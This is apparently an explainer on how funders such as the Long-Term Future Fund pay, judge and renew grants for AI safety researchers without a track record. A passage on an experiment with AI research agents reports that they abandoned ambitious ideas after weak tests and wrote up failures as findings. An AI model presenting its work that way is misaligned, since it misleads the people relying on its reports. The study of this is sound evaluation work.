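# Funding unproven researchers in AI safety: grant size, staged payment, renewal and unfinished work

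## Who pays for AI safety research by people without a track record?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems act on goals that nobody meant to give them. Researchers call the second problem alignment. Most safety researchers are paid a salary by an AI company, a university, a non-profit institute or, since 2023, a government body. A smaller number work independently, with funders paying them directly. Many of these had published little or nothing when they received their first payment, so they had no track record of finished work by which a stranger could judge them.

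Someone in this position is usually called an "independent researcher", meaning a researcher with no employer. Funders also use the term more loosely. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced a $7.5 million gift, uses "independent research" for any work done outside the big AI companies, including work by a Yale professor.

### What a grant to an individual pays for

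Grants mostly pay for researchers' time, through stipends that cover living costs for some months. They may also cover computing (rented processors, or fees for access to commercial models), a desk in a shared office, and travel. In 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), for years the best-known funder of researchers without a track record, granted $115,411 to a team working on steering vectors, a way of changing a language model's behaviour by adding numbers to its internal state. The grant covered stipends for five people, office space and travel, according to *April 2023: Long-Term Future Fund grant recommendations* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Other funders provide resources instead of money. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers credits on Tinker, the company's service for training models, which mainly help people whose living costs are already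 covered.

An employer provides a manager, typically handles payroll taxes and often provides health insurance. An independent researcher pays for the taxes and insurance out of the stipend, and often has nobody responsible for noticing that a project has stalled. A PhD place usually brings several years of funding, a supervisor and a degree, while a grant to an individual may last three or six months and leave the researcher with only the work written in that time. An ordinary university research grant goes to the university, which employs the researcher, monitors the spending, keeps a share for overheads and normally allows applications only from people who already hold a post.

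Because the grants are short, researchers keep track of their runway, the time left before the money runs out. A funder may pay the whole grant at the start or split it into tranches, each paid on a set date or when a condition is met. A condition is called a milestone if it is a result or piece of work that both sides agreed on in advance. When the runway gets short, the researcher can ask for a renewal, a new grant to carry on. The LTFF gave Alexander Turner, who led the steering-vector team, $30,000 in 2020, and by 2023 it had approved four more grants to him or his team. Upskilling grants pay people to learn the skills of the field, and any research they produce is a bonus.

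### The Long-Term Future Fund and the FTX collapse

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) opened in 2017 as part of EA Funds, a grantmaking organisation that grew out of effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good with one's money and time. According to *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime (LTFF and EAIF only)*, it accepted requests for $1,000 to $500,000, and sometimes more. A handful of fund managers with jobs elsewhere read the applications, generally spending three to ten hours a week on them. Asya Bergal chaired the fund from February 2021. Her *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) gives the counts that best show how this kind of funding grew.

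In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. The ratio of grants to applications rose from 16% to 30%. The average grant fell slightly, from about $38,000 to about $35,000, so nearly all of the extra money went to paying more people.

Bergal attributes part of the growth to a change she pushed through, from three fixed rounds a year to applications at any time. She thinks this brought in good grants that other funders never had the chance to make, but it also overwhelmed the managers. The median wait for an answer was 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, though some applicants waited far longer. Bergal says the fund's culture went from "lively epistemic forum" to "solitary grantmaking machine".

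Her later period spans the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had put part of his fortune into a charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, which in 2022 became one of the largest funders of work on AI risk. In November 2022 the exchange went bankrupt and that money stopped. The field as a whole then had less money, while applications to the LTFF rose from an average of 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in early 2023.

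Every funder has a funding bar, the lowest expected value at which its staff will still approve a grant, and the bar depends on how much money is available. The LTFF's managers raised theirs at the end of 2022. Bergal and colleagues applied the new bar to the scores they had given earlier that year and calculated that 28% of the grants they had already made would have failed it, assuming the managers had scored consistently. By 3 July 2023 the fund had just under $1 million in reserve, after spending about $1 million a month that spring, and the managers put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared even the higher bar.

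The LTFF was also less independent of other funders than applicants may have thought. About 45% of its 2022 funding came from Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving, and the managers were trying to reduce that dependence just as the FTX money disappeared.

### Regrantors, career grants and mentored programmes

Before its collapse, the FTX Future Fund gave away part of its money through regrantors, people who award a larger donor's money at their own discretion. A commenter on Bergal's post repeated a rumour that FTX had between 100 and 200 regrantors and grant recommenders. Since then, Manifund has been the main venue for regranting. *Funding*, a directory of AI safety funders, describes it as a platform where regrantors direct their own pools of money to listed projects. Manifund grew out of Manifold, a prediction-market site whose three founders had lived on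 a four-month, $200,000 LTFF grant in 2022.

An LTFF manager had to work through whatever applications came in, while a regrantor, as Bergal points out in the same discussion, picks the grants that most excite them and does it in their own time. This makes regranting easier to staff. In 2023 Manifund had 16 regrantors, including Adam Gleave, a former LTFF manager, while the LTFF struggled to hire. Bergal considered turning the LTFF into something similar, but guessed that it would then miss a number of good grants that had come in through its open form. It would presumably also miss unknown applicants with no friends among the regrantors.

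Most of the money Coefficient Giving gives away comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Its scheme for individuals pays for career changes, so applicants don't need a research project. The examples in Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* include a recent physics PhD who wants six months to teach themselves machine learning and try some projects, a software engineer who wants three months to get certificates in information security, and a professor who wants a year's sabbatical. The written application consists of a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, a half-page budget, a CV and a few further questions. Staff aim to review proposals within six weeks. They ask grantees to report any other income, and may cut the grant or change its length accordingly.

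Many newcomers enter through mentored programmes, of which MATS is the best known. It pairs people who want to do alignment research with established researchers who guide them through a project. By the end, at least one person in the field has seen the newcomer work, which helps a lot if the newcomer has published nothing. In June 2022, when MATS was an eight-week programme, the LTFF gave it $316,000, a grant that Bergal later counted among the fund's great ones. MATS has since expanded beyond research itself. Its *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a stream in which grantmakers are the mentors and participants can help process incoming proposals. AI companies run similar fellowships. The Anthropic Fellows Program, for instance, gives outsiders a stipend, computing and a mentor from the company's staff for some months.

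### Programmes that suit an established team better

The Alignment Project was formally open to independent researchers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, launched it in July 2025 with a coalition of companies, charities and other governments. OpenAI, one of the donors, counts it among the largest funds so far for alignment research outside the big AI companies. UK AISI's *How to apply* lists independent teams anywhere in the world as eligible, but the assessors also looked for a team with the "expertise, experience, and track record" to deliver. The institute pays monthly in arrears against milestone reports, with an advance only in exceptional cases, so a person with no savings and no employer would have trouble getting through the first month.

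The results also lean towards established researchers. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications came in, the institute shortlisted 101 and the coalition funded 60, or about 7%. The programme's £27 million averages around £450,000 a project, more than ten times a typical LTFF grant. The three projects the institute chose to illustrate the range belong to LawZero, the non-profit that the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio founded; economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere; and two Stanford scientists. Three projects are a poor sample of 60, so the rest may well include unknown researchers. UK AISI's *Grants* describes the institute's smaller Challenge Fund more narrowly, as being for researchers at academic and non-profit institutions.

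The AI Safety Fund, administered by the non-profit Meridian Institute, has more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies. Its first round paid for ways of testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities, and all of the money went to researchers the fund had approached, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Researchers unknown to the organisers therefore had no way to get a grant in that round, though open calls were to follow.

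Schmidt Sciences' Science of Trustworthy AI programme is not aimed at individuals. Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* advertises it to faculty and career researchers, with a preference for proposals that join several lead investigators and laboratories. The programme has two tiers, and the funder is most interested in the larger one, which starts at $1 million.

### How things stand in late 2026

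The LTFF is closing after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total. The fund's outgoing lead gives several reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* (2026): many other funders now make grants of this kind, the managers have other work they think is more useful, and the grants he was most excited about were often legally awkward for the charity that housed the fund. He lists grants to individuals among the awkward ones. About $2.8 million of the remaining money will go to existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million to a successor.

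That successor is the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched with a full-time head in place of part-time managers. Individuals can apply at any time, but the emphasis has shifted. The fund's founders argue that the field already has plenty of ways to find and train people but lacks new organisations, so an applicant who wants to start an organisation is probably a better fit than one who wants six months to think. The fund is also still small. Its seed grant of about $1 million would pay for some two dozen grants at the LTFF's lifetime average.

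Most of the LTFF's leftover money will pass through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Oliver Habryka, one of the LTFF's managers, started this year. Evaluators rank projects, each donor chooses which evaluators to trust and how much, and donors who want to fund the same project share the cost. Applicants do not have to be charities. According to *Lightcone Commons*, the launch post, the first round should distribute about $20 million, with further rounds about every three months if all goes well.

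Two smaller sources of funding remain. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers money, office space and computing, and gives priority to people who will come in person to its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin. The listings site fundsforNGOs puts the budget at about $3 million a year. Coefficient Giving has a separate call for what it calls capacity building, such as courses, career advice and educational media on AI risk. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* lists this as open to individuals as well as organisations.

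| Programme | Can an individual apply? | Size of grant | State in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, career development | Yes, any country, any career stage | No stated range | Open, rolling |
| Coefficient Giving, capacity building (from UC Santa Cruz) | Yes, but not for research as such | About $300,000 on average, varies widely | Open |
| Transformative AI Fund (EA Funds) | Yes | Typically under $150,000, rarely above $300,000 | Open, rolling |
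| *Lightcone Commons* | Yes | No stated range | Open, rolling |
| Foresight Institute | Yes, ideally near a hub | Generally $10,000 to $100,000 (from fundsforNGOs) | Open to 31 October |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Yes | Up to $50,000, in credits only | Launched in August |
| Alignment Project (UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*) | Independent teams could | £50,000 to £1 million | Closed, repeat unlikely in 2026 |
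| Schmidt Sciences (from Oregon State University) | Aimed at faculty and laboratories | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to over $5 million | Closed in May |

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) closed in April 2025. It set aside roughly $40 million for grants of $50,000 to $5 million and was open to people who had barely thought about the subject, but it referred individuals who wanted to build a career in the field to the career programme.

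Acceptance rates are harder to find than grant sizes. Coefficient Giving sets no quota for its career grants and gives no acceptance rate on the programme's page. EA Funds promises to publish figures regularly, starting with a report before the end of 2026. For now, the closest guide for individuals is the LTFF's record from January 2022 to April 2023, when its managers accepted 37% of applications, or 50% excluding those they rejected at first glance. These figures are dated, because the fund is closing and much of the period predates the higher bar.

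Funding may soon grow a great deal. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that fortunes made in AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give. But that money depends on AI companies staying valuable. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely it is that the leading companies lose about 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another long-standing donor to the field, are also heavily invested in AI. One person who commented on his draft got an estimate of 10% from an AI model and would, if anything, have guessed higher. A crash in AI would hit several donors at once, whereas FTX was a single donor. Another comment was that this might not matter so much because safety funding would be worth much less if AI had stalled, though that wouldn't help a researcher with only three months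 of funding left.

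## How do funders judge someone who has no results yet?

In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund recommended $30,000 for Alexander Turner, a third-year PhD student who wanted to spend more time on alignment. Turner was working on impact measures, which score how much an AI system changes its surroundings so that designers can limit the change. Oliver Habryka, who wrote up the grant, recommended it even though he thought this line of research was very unlikely to help with the core of the alignment problem (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019).

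Turner's way of working impressed Habryka. Turner had reviewed many mathematics textbooks on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field's discussion happens, and had asked strangers there what to study next. He had started on an open problem long before finishing the usual reading, and quickly came up with something new. But Habryka thought he would have recommended a smaller grant, or none, if researchers he trusted had not been excited about impact measures. He gave his own opinion of the research less weight than Turner's habits and other people's opinions.

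By 2023, after several further grants, Habryka still disagreed with Turner's choice of research directions but called the grants probably among the best the fund had made in recent years. According to Bergal and colleagues, this was because Turner kept getting interesting results from approaches Habryka had expected to be fruitless. Turner is a single case, and nobody has counted the people who studied just as diligently in public but produced nothing.

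### References and conversations

Funders often use references to judge work they can't judge themselves. When Habryka recommended $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy, who develops a mathematical theory of learning agents, he had engaged little with the theory and had found nobody who could explain it to him in a straightforward way. He relied on positive references and on comments of hers that showed a deep understanding of alignment. Relying on references works if the referees have followed the mathematics. If they are also going by reputation, several references may all repeat the same opinion.

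Talking with the applicant gives more direct evidence, but only of what the evaluator can notice. In the 2019 round, another LTFF manager, Alex Zhu, recommended $30,000 each for three people doing "deconfusion" research, which tries to make vague concepts precise. He said in nearly the same terms each time that the direction was promising and that he learned a lot about AI safety whenever they talked. He had co-founded a company with one of the three. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older alignment organisation, were to assess the quality of the work later.

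Funders can make references easier to compare by giving referees set questions. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, MATS sends referees a form with its own questions instead of asking for a letter. This helps against vague praise, but it doesn't help someone who lives in a city with no AI safety researchers and has nobody to name.

### Forum posts and comments

Posts and comments show a stranger how someone reasons and takes criticism over months, which no application form can, so they seem an obvious way to find people without connections. But a forum reader observed in 2019 that most of the people who had received independent-research grants in the LTFF's April and August rounds had almost no online presence. Turner was one of two exceptions. The reader would rather have funded people who left interesting comments on LessWrong and named five, including Evan Hubinger, who later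 became an LTFF manager.

One of the fund's managers replied that he shared the preference but that such people rarely applied. Some of the grantees had come through Zhu's networking. One of the five then said he had applied and been turned down. He admitted that he had put little effort into the application, but he also had no references because he didn't know many researchers. He suspected that people post online partly because they have no colleagues to give them feedback. If he was right, people with a good forum record tend to lack good references, and a funder who insists on both will miss many people who have only one.

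Forum records also favour fluent writers who share the forum's tastes. Another reader pointed out that most alignment researchers hardly posted on LessWrong, so a funder who looked only there would get a distorted picture of the field.

### Work tests and credentials

A work test is a small piece of research done as part of an application. Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor who works on mechanistic interpretability (the study of what neural networks compute internally), asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a problem of their choice and write up what they learned (*Neel Nanda MATS applications open*, 2025). About 32 people then entered a paid five-week trial, and about eight of them went on to the full programme (*Neel Nanda MATS Applications*). The trial is arguably the better test, since 12 hours is too short to show what someone does after a month without progress.

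MATS has tested whether a short exercise in judging a hypothetical research direction predicts which applicants its mentors will rank for a place. About 2,200 people applied for some 120 places in its summer 2026 cohort, and 393 of them took the optional exercise. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that a randomly chosen ranked applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen unranked one about 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A composite score for research, technical and soft skills, which a language model had graded from the application materials, did about equally well at 62%.

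Both figures are modest, but the two scores were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.03), so combining them should work better than using either alone. Mentors ranked 47% of the applicants in the test's top tier and 12% of those in the bottom tier. These figures measure agreement with mentors, who seem to have known the test results when they chose. The analysis doesn't address whether high scorers go on to do better research.

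The composite is also about the closest thing to a test of credentials. Its formula cuts an applicant's research score by 40% if their experience is distant from the stream they applied to. MATS says it looks for talent that traditional pipelines might overlook, and the discount lowers those people's scores. It may be justified, since a biologist's publications are probably weaker evidence of ability in interpretability than a computer scientist's, but it will sometimes cause MATS to miss the kind of applicant it is looking for.

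Credentials seem to predict whether people can execute better than they predict whether a project is worth doing. Linchuan Zhang recommended the LTFF's grant to the founders of Manifold largely because it would put three engineers of roughly Google's standard onto useful work. In 2023 he judged that the team was performing at or moderately above expectations, but he had become more confused about the grant's total value.

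### Mentored programmes and nominations

A MATS mentor who writes a reference has watched the participant work for 12 weeks and met with them for at least an hour each week. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in the field. But it selected them from a much larger pool, so the figure doesn't show how much is due to the programme's teaching rather than the abilities they already had.

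Alumni also get practice at applying for grants. MATS has had participants write a research plan designed to resemble an ideal LTFF application, so a former participant's proposal may look better than that of an equally able outsider without that practice. The programme is full-time and mostly in person in Berkeley or London, and only about one applicant in twenty gets an offer. A funder who requires applicants to have completed MATS therefore leaves most of the decision to its mentors.

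FAR.AI, a non-profit that does safety research, also gives out grants from $12 million it received from Open Philanthropy. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* says the programme is for academics and independent researchers, but that it considers only people nominated by experts with a strong track record, because its capacity to evaluate is limited. The four recipients it lists all work at universities. Nominators risk some of their reputation on each name, which filters out bad applicants reasonably well. But they can only name people they have met or whose work they have read, so a researcher unknown to them can't be considered. FAR.AI has said it plans open calls.

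### Adverse selection among funders

Suppose half of the applicants in a field are worth funding, and the best-informed funder approves 80% of the good ones and 20% of the weak ones. Of every 100 applicants it turns down 10 good ones and 40 weak ones. A second funder who meets only these 50 should start from a one-in-five chance that an applicant is worth funding, however good the proposal looks. If the second funder knows nothing of the rejections, it will assume one in two. Economists call this adverse selection: the applicants whom others have turned down for undisclosed reasons collect at the funder that knows least. (The numbers are made up, but the effect appears whenever the first funder is better than chance.)

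Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had rejected some people for faking data or harming colleagues. They rejected one applicant because a scientist in the neighbouring field told them that the supposedly new line of work was already common there. More often, they rejected people whose earlier research they had funded and found mediocre. Some of the rejected projects later got money elsewhere. Several donors told the managers that they had funded a project because they were confident the LTFF would fund it and they could do so faster. In some of those cases, the LTFF had already rejected the project.

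Funders have reasons not to publish their judgments of applicants. The information may be private, explaining a rejection takes time, and a negative public judgment can end the career of a researcher who isn't yet established. So managers at different funders ask each other about applicants in private, but not for every grant. By 2023, Manifund had made about 20 grants and checked with other funders on two of them.

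When funders check an applicant privately with each other, one evaluator's mistaken lukewarm opinion can spread to all of them, and the applicant never gets the chance to answer it. Critics of the practice have argued that funders should make fraud public and otherwise let each other decide independently. That seems right for judgements about the quality of an idea, because one funder may then back a good project the others missed. The start-up programme Y Combinator and others turned down Manifold's founders before the LTFF funded them. Sharing seems more justified for evidence of missed work or dishonesty, which a second funder could hardly discover from a proposal.

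### Overworked evaluators and personal networks

A former LTFF manager, replying to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, wrote that fund managers had very little time and training but a fair amount of power. They therefore relied on personal networks and other people's impressions, and applicants they already knew were much more likely to get money. The fund found it easy to pay people from effective altruism and the rationalist community around LessWrong, but was much less likely to spot a promising outsider. The former manager left for lack of time and decided not to return because they had become sceptical of moving money within existing social circles with so little supervision, especially after FTX.

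The 2019 grants support this. Habryka recommended $30,000 for Tegan McCaslin, who had recently left a forecasting organisation, partly because he thought it was easier to find a new place for someone who had already earned the community's trust than to find someone new. He had read only a little of her research and said it was not the reason for the grant. His argument is reasonable for any one decision, but if every grant manager follows it, few new people will get funded.

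The critic proposed hiring people with more time and less expertise, from a wider pool. Asya Bergal agreed in theory, but had found that weaker evaluators sometimes turned down grants she thought were really good, or missed a serious flaw. She couldn't tell from their summaries when this had happened, so she read the full applications herself. Someone from SoGive, a small charity evaluator, reported better results. Junior staff there joined video calls with applicants and wrote up notes, and senior colleagues rarely wanted to revive an application that a junior one would have rejected. But SoGive had only about 26 applicants, compared with roughly 1,000 a year at the LTFF.

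Regrantors spread funding decisions across more networks, but each network is still just as personal. Manifund reportedly struggled to get its regrantors to give their money away. One suggestion was to take a $2,000 deposit from each and return it after they had donated half their budget. Open calls give people outside these networks a chance, but only if somebody has time to read their applications.

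Full-time staff are now more common among funders, but how to judge someone with no results is still unsettled. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Coefficient Giving announced that it was hiring more grantmakers and had closed an open call to free up time to seek out founders itself. In the comments, a staff member said the generalist jobs often suit people straight out of university and named four colleagues as examples. A reader pointed out that all the recent graduates among them had gone to Harvard or Oxford.

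### Would more money with less vetting help?

Coefficient Giving expects a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year. If it hires one person fewer, that money is usually delayed by another year. A reader who has worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) found this hard to believe. SFF takes on people who know the community, gives them a month or two, and lets them move millions to organisations that seem good and short of money. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving could do the same, and if it does harm, SFF should stop.

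Coefficient Giving replied that an organisation with a funding gap may be waiting in its queue, trying to diversify its donors, or unable to spend more money well enough to meet the funding standard. In some cases its staff also had discouraging private information, and they wondered whether SFF's grantmakers would have chosen differently with more time. Neither side had results to compare. SFF's method also relies on organisations having reputations, which unproven researchers lack.

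Supporters of light vetting for individuals borrow an argument from venture capital, where one very large success makes up for many failures. Suppose that of 100 projects, one is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each and the rest are worth nothing. Funding all of them yields +600, while a cautious funder might have screened out the one that mattered. But if two are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each, funding everything loses 1,000. The disagreement is therefore about how bad the worst grants are. Six months of unproductive reading wastes only the stipend, but paying a reckless person to speak for the field or publish something dangerous could do harm that outlasts the grant.

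Another objection is that weak research does harm as it accumulates. One alignment researcher, arguing against a huge injection of government money, compared the problem to a farmer who ties a ribbon to the tree where a leprechaun's gold is buried, then returns to find a ribbon on every tree. If most of a field does poor work, he argued, newcomers learn from it and outside donors can't tell which experts to trust. He thought alignment was especially vulnerable because it has no equivalent of a clinical trial to show whether an idea worked. His opponents answered that France's many permanent, publicly paid positions had helped make it a leader in pure mathematics, and that existing funders mostly rely on superficial markers anyway. The mathematics comparison is weak because other mathematicians can check a proof, whereas an alignment paper may contain correct mathematics that has nothing to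 do with real AI systems.

Light vetting seems reasonable for small grants whose worst likely outcome is wasted money. The LTFF did this in 2019, when Habryka accepted less vetting for a $10,000 study grant because it was the smallest of the round and unlikely to do harm. The case for light vetting is much weaker for larger grants, or for work whose quality nobody can check afterwards.

### When a competent-looking paper is cheap to produce

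All of this assumes that good written work took its author some skill. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested how far that skill can be replaced by AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional money for computing. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work.

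The agents did all the engineering, reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, unconvincing tests and written up the failures as findings. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

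The agents' opening hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors had started with. This is the most awkward detail for a funder, because plausible hypotheses are most of what a research proposal contains. An applicant can now get them from an AI system, along with working code and a tidy paper, so none of these shows much about the applicant. The agents failed at deciding what would count as an answer and when to start again, and a funder can tell whether an applicant does these well only by seeing how a project developed.

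This evidence is thin. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, there were only two research questions, and some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test stronger models, which may do better. Conference acceptance was a noisy signal even before AI-written papers. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. When papers take little work to produce, somebody can submit many and mention only the ones that got in.

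Funders could use AI reviewers to cope with the volume. In the experiment, AI reviewers found many of the flaws the human experts found, but buried the fatal ones among minor complaints. One tool recommended accepting early drafts. Both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether AI reviewers would recognise a good one.

MATS bans language models from writing any part of an application unless a particular test allows them, and may disqualify people who use them. It has reason to worry, because the 24 people it flagged for misusing AI tools in the research-taste exercise had almost the same average score (64.2) as the top tier (64.4). Mentors ranked only three of the 24. Nobody knows how many others used AI without getting caught. Nanda instead gave applicants advice on using language models for the research task, which at least tests them under the conditions they would work in.

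Funders can still ask for evidence that is harder to fake, such as a dated research log or a conversation about why the applicant abandoned an earlier idea. Evaluating this evidence takes time, which is what funders lack most. Relying more on references and nominations would be quicker, but it would hurt people whose only way to get funded used to be a good piece of writing.

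## How large and how long should a first grant be?

In 2023, at the request of its legal team, the LTFF published its method for setting grant sizes. Caleb Parikh, the director of EA Funds, explained it in an appendix to that year's report by Bergal and colleagues.

### The 70% rule

A fund manager estimated what the applicant would earn for similar work in industry, in the place where they planned to work, and compared about 70% of that salary with the requested amount. If the two were close, the fund paid the requested amount. If they were far apart, the manager considered raising or lowering the grant, depending on factors such as the applicant's earlier work. The fund's chair and Parikh then reviewed the amount. Parikh said managers used the 70% figure especially for new, unproven grantees.

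If a manager thinks an applicant could earn $120,000 a year as a programmer in their home city, a 30% discount brings the grant to $84,000 a year, or $42,000 for six months. An applicant who asks for $40,000 gets it, while one who asks for $60,000 probably gets less. One who asks for $15,000 may well get only that, because managers were more likely to cut a high request than to raise a low one. This saves the fund money at the expense of applicants who don't know what other people are paid. Publishing the rule helps them a little. Oliver Habryka, who used the same discount, wanted a standard that applicants could work out for themselves without a long negotiation.

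The managers chose a figure somewhat below an industry salary. Very low stipends lead able people to take jobs in industry instead, and Parikh thought some grantees could earn more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at an AI company. But a stipend that matches a salary attracts people who want an income without a boss, and Habryka worried about applicants who expected little supervision and thought they could get away without much visible progress. A 30% pay cut should put many of them off, and it leaves money for other grants.

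But the pay cut only deters people if the manager's estimate of their earnings is right, and that is hard to estimate for someone with no track record. If the manager guesses $120,000 and the applicant's best real offer is $70,000, a stipend of 70 per cent of the guess, or $84,000, is a raise. The fund doesn't seem to have applied the rule literally to the highest earners. Seventy per cent of $400,000 is $280,000, but the largest stipend for one person in the 2023 report was $220,000 for a year. It went to Alexander Turner, who had published a good deal by then.

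### Is 70% too much or too little?

A reader of the 2023 report asked why the fund didn't pay what grantees would earn in academia, since many did academic research. PhD stipends are far lower than industry salaries, so the same money would have supported more people. Someone replied that universities also offer professors prestige and job security, whereas a fund can only offer money. That is a good answer for professors, but most of the fund's grantees were at the level of a PhD student, a postdoc or a new professor. PhD students don't have job security either, but they get a degree and a supervisor. A grant without these probably has to pay more than a PhD stipend to attract the same person. Nobody in the discussion tried to estimate how much more.

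Another reader, whose organisation treats patients in rural Uganda, found it hard to reconcile spending $100,000 on six months of one person's AI safety work with the 50,000 or more patients his organisation could treat for that money. He attributed this to a disagreement about which causes to support, and he was probably right, because cutting the stipend by a third would not have changed the comparison much.

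Habryka thought self-employed people should be paid roughly 20% to 40% more than employees, because they cover their own insurance, taxes and administration. By that standard, a self-employed person would need $144,000 to $168,000 to match the programmer's $120,000 salary, and an $84,000 stipend is only 50% to 58% of that. If the fund adds the premium after taking off the 30%, the stipend rises to about $101,000 to $118,000, which is close to the original salary. Parikh's steps don't include a separate allowance for these costs, so the same rule could mean a large pay cut or almost none, depending on whether the fund adds the premium.

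The amount also affects whether the applicant gets funded at all. One LTFF manager described comparing each proposal with a typical grant at the funding bar. If a proposal cost three times as much, he asked whether he would rather fund three of the typical ones. A person who asks for $60,000 instead of $30,000 therefore has to look about twice as promising. After the FTX collapse, Habryka considered cutting stipends substantially so that projects could better survive a loss of funding, even if some talented people left. He had not decided when the report came out.

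### What the grants paid

The 2023 report lists grants from January 2022 to April 2023. The stipends for beginners vary far more than the 70% rule would suggest.

| Purpose of the grant | Length | Total | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upskilling in technical AI safety | 3 months | $1,000 | $333 |
| Upskilling and research on AI hardware | 3 months | $48,000 | $16,000 |
| Upskilling and theoretical research | 6 months | $6,000 | $1,000 |
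| Upskilling through collaboration and self-study | 6 months | $50,000 | $8,333 |
| Study to enter the field | 12 months | $14,000 | $1,167 |
| Upskilling to prepare for a job in the field | 12 months | $110,000 | $9,167 |
| Continuing a MATS project | 3 months | $24,000 | $8,000 |
| Continuing a MATS project | 4 months | $32,000 | $8,000 |

Location explains some of the gap. The $6,000 grant went to someone in Buenos Aires, where programmers earn much less than in San Francisco. Some grantees may also have had savings or other income and asked only for what they lacked. But one beginner's time is unlikely to have been worth 48 times another's, and the fund's habit of accepting low requests probably explains part of the difference.

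The $8,000 a month for people continuing a MATS project looks more like a standard rate. It comes to $96,000 a year, which is 70% of an industry salary of about $137,000. Other grants paid close to this rate. For example, a team of four that had started its project at MATS received $167,480 for six months, or about $7,000 per person per month. The manager who recommended the grant had reservations because none of the four had an established research record, but two researchers had given them strong references and he wanted to see how they would do.

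A funder can also learn something from a first grant that is much smaller than a living wage. The person who received $1,000 for three months of study in July 2022 received $5,000 in February 2023 for another three months, to work on an experiment that the researcher Evan Hubinger had proposed. The first grant was a cheap way to find out whether someone would keep going, but this only works for people who can support themselves by other means.

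### Grant sizes since 2023

The LTFF's average grant stayed small, at about $38,000. It paid out 141 grants worth about $5.4 million between May 2023 and March 2024, according to Zhang, Parikh and colleagues. EA Funds wants the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, to keep backing small, early projects. Its staff write that a first $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens, and that many institutional funders don't make grants of that size. $25,000 pays one person for about three months at the rate for continuing a MATS project.

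Much of the newer money comes in far larger amounts. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* reports that Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind offers founders up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation around it. In *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, Astralis Foundation invites proposals on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe, and expects most grants to be between $100,000 and $2 million. Someone who wants to cover six months of rent and food while learning the field needs less than $100,000.

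Some funders cover part of a self-employed researcher's extra costs directly. Foresight Institute lets applicants choose any combination of money, office space and computing, so someone whose savings cover their rent can ask for only the office space and computing.

### How soon a grantee has to reapply

Asya Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* gives the fund's mean reply time over its whole history as 54 days (about 1.8 months), although she called the figure very unstable. At that rate, a researcher with a six-month grant who wants to know before it ends whether they will get another has to reapply after 4.2 months. With a three-month grant, they have to reapply after 1.2 months, or about five weeks.

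A researcher who applies for renewal before the first grant ends can only describe the work done so far. The funder therefore judges the researcher on about 70% of the period it paid for if the grant lasts six months, and about 40% if it lasts three. These figures overstate how much research a beginner can show, because the first weeks often go on reading and getting the software to work.

With the LTFF's median wait of 29 days, the numbers are more comfortable, at about five months for the longer grant and two for the shorter. But half of the applicants waited longer, and a small number waited so long that the mean was higher than the median. Someone who can't pay their rent without the grant has to plan for a very long wait. In 2023 Bergal changed the application form to warn people that the fund might miss their deadline and to suggest that they apply elsewhere too.

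| Funder and reply time | Latest time to reapply: 3-month grant | 6-month grant | 12-month grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF median, 2022 to April 2023: 29 days | 2.0 months | 5.0 months | 11.0 months |
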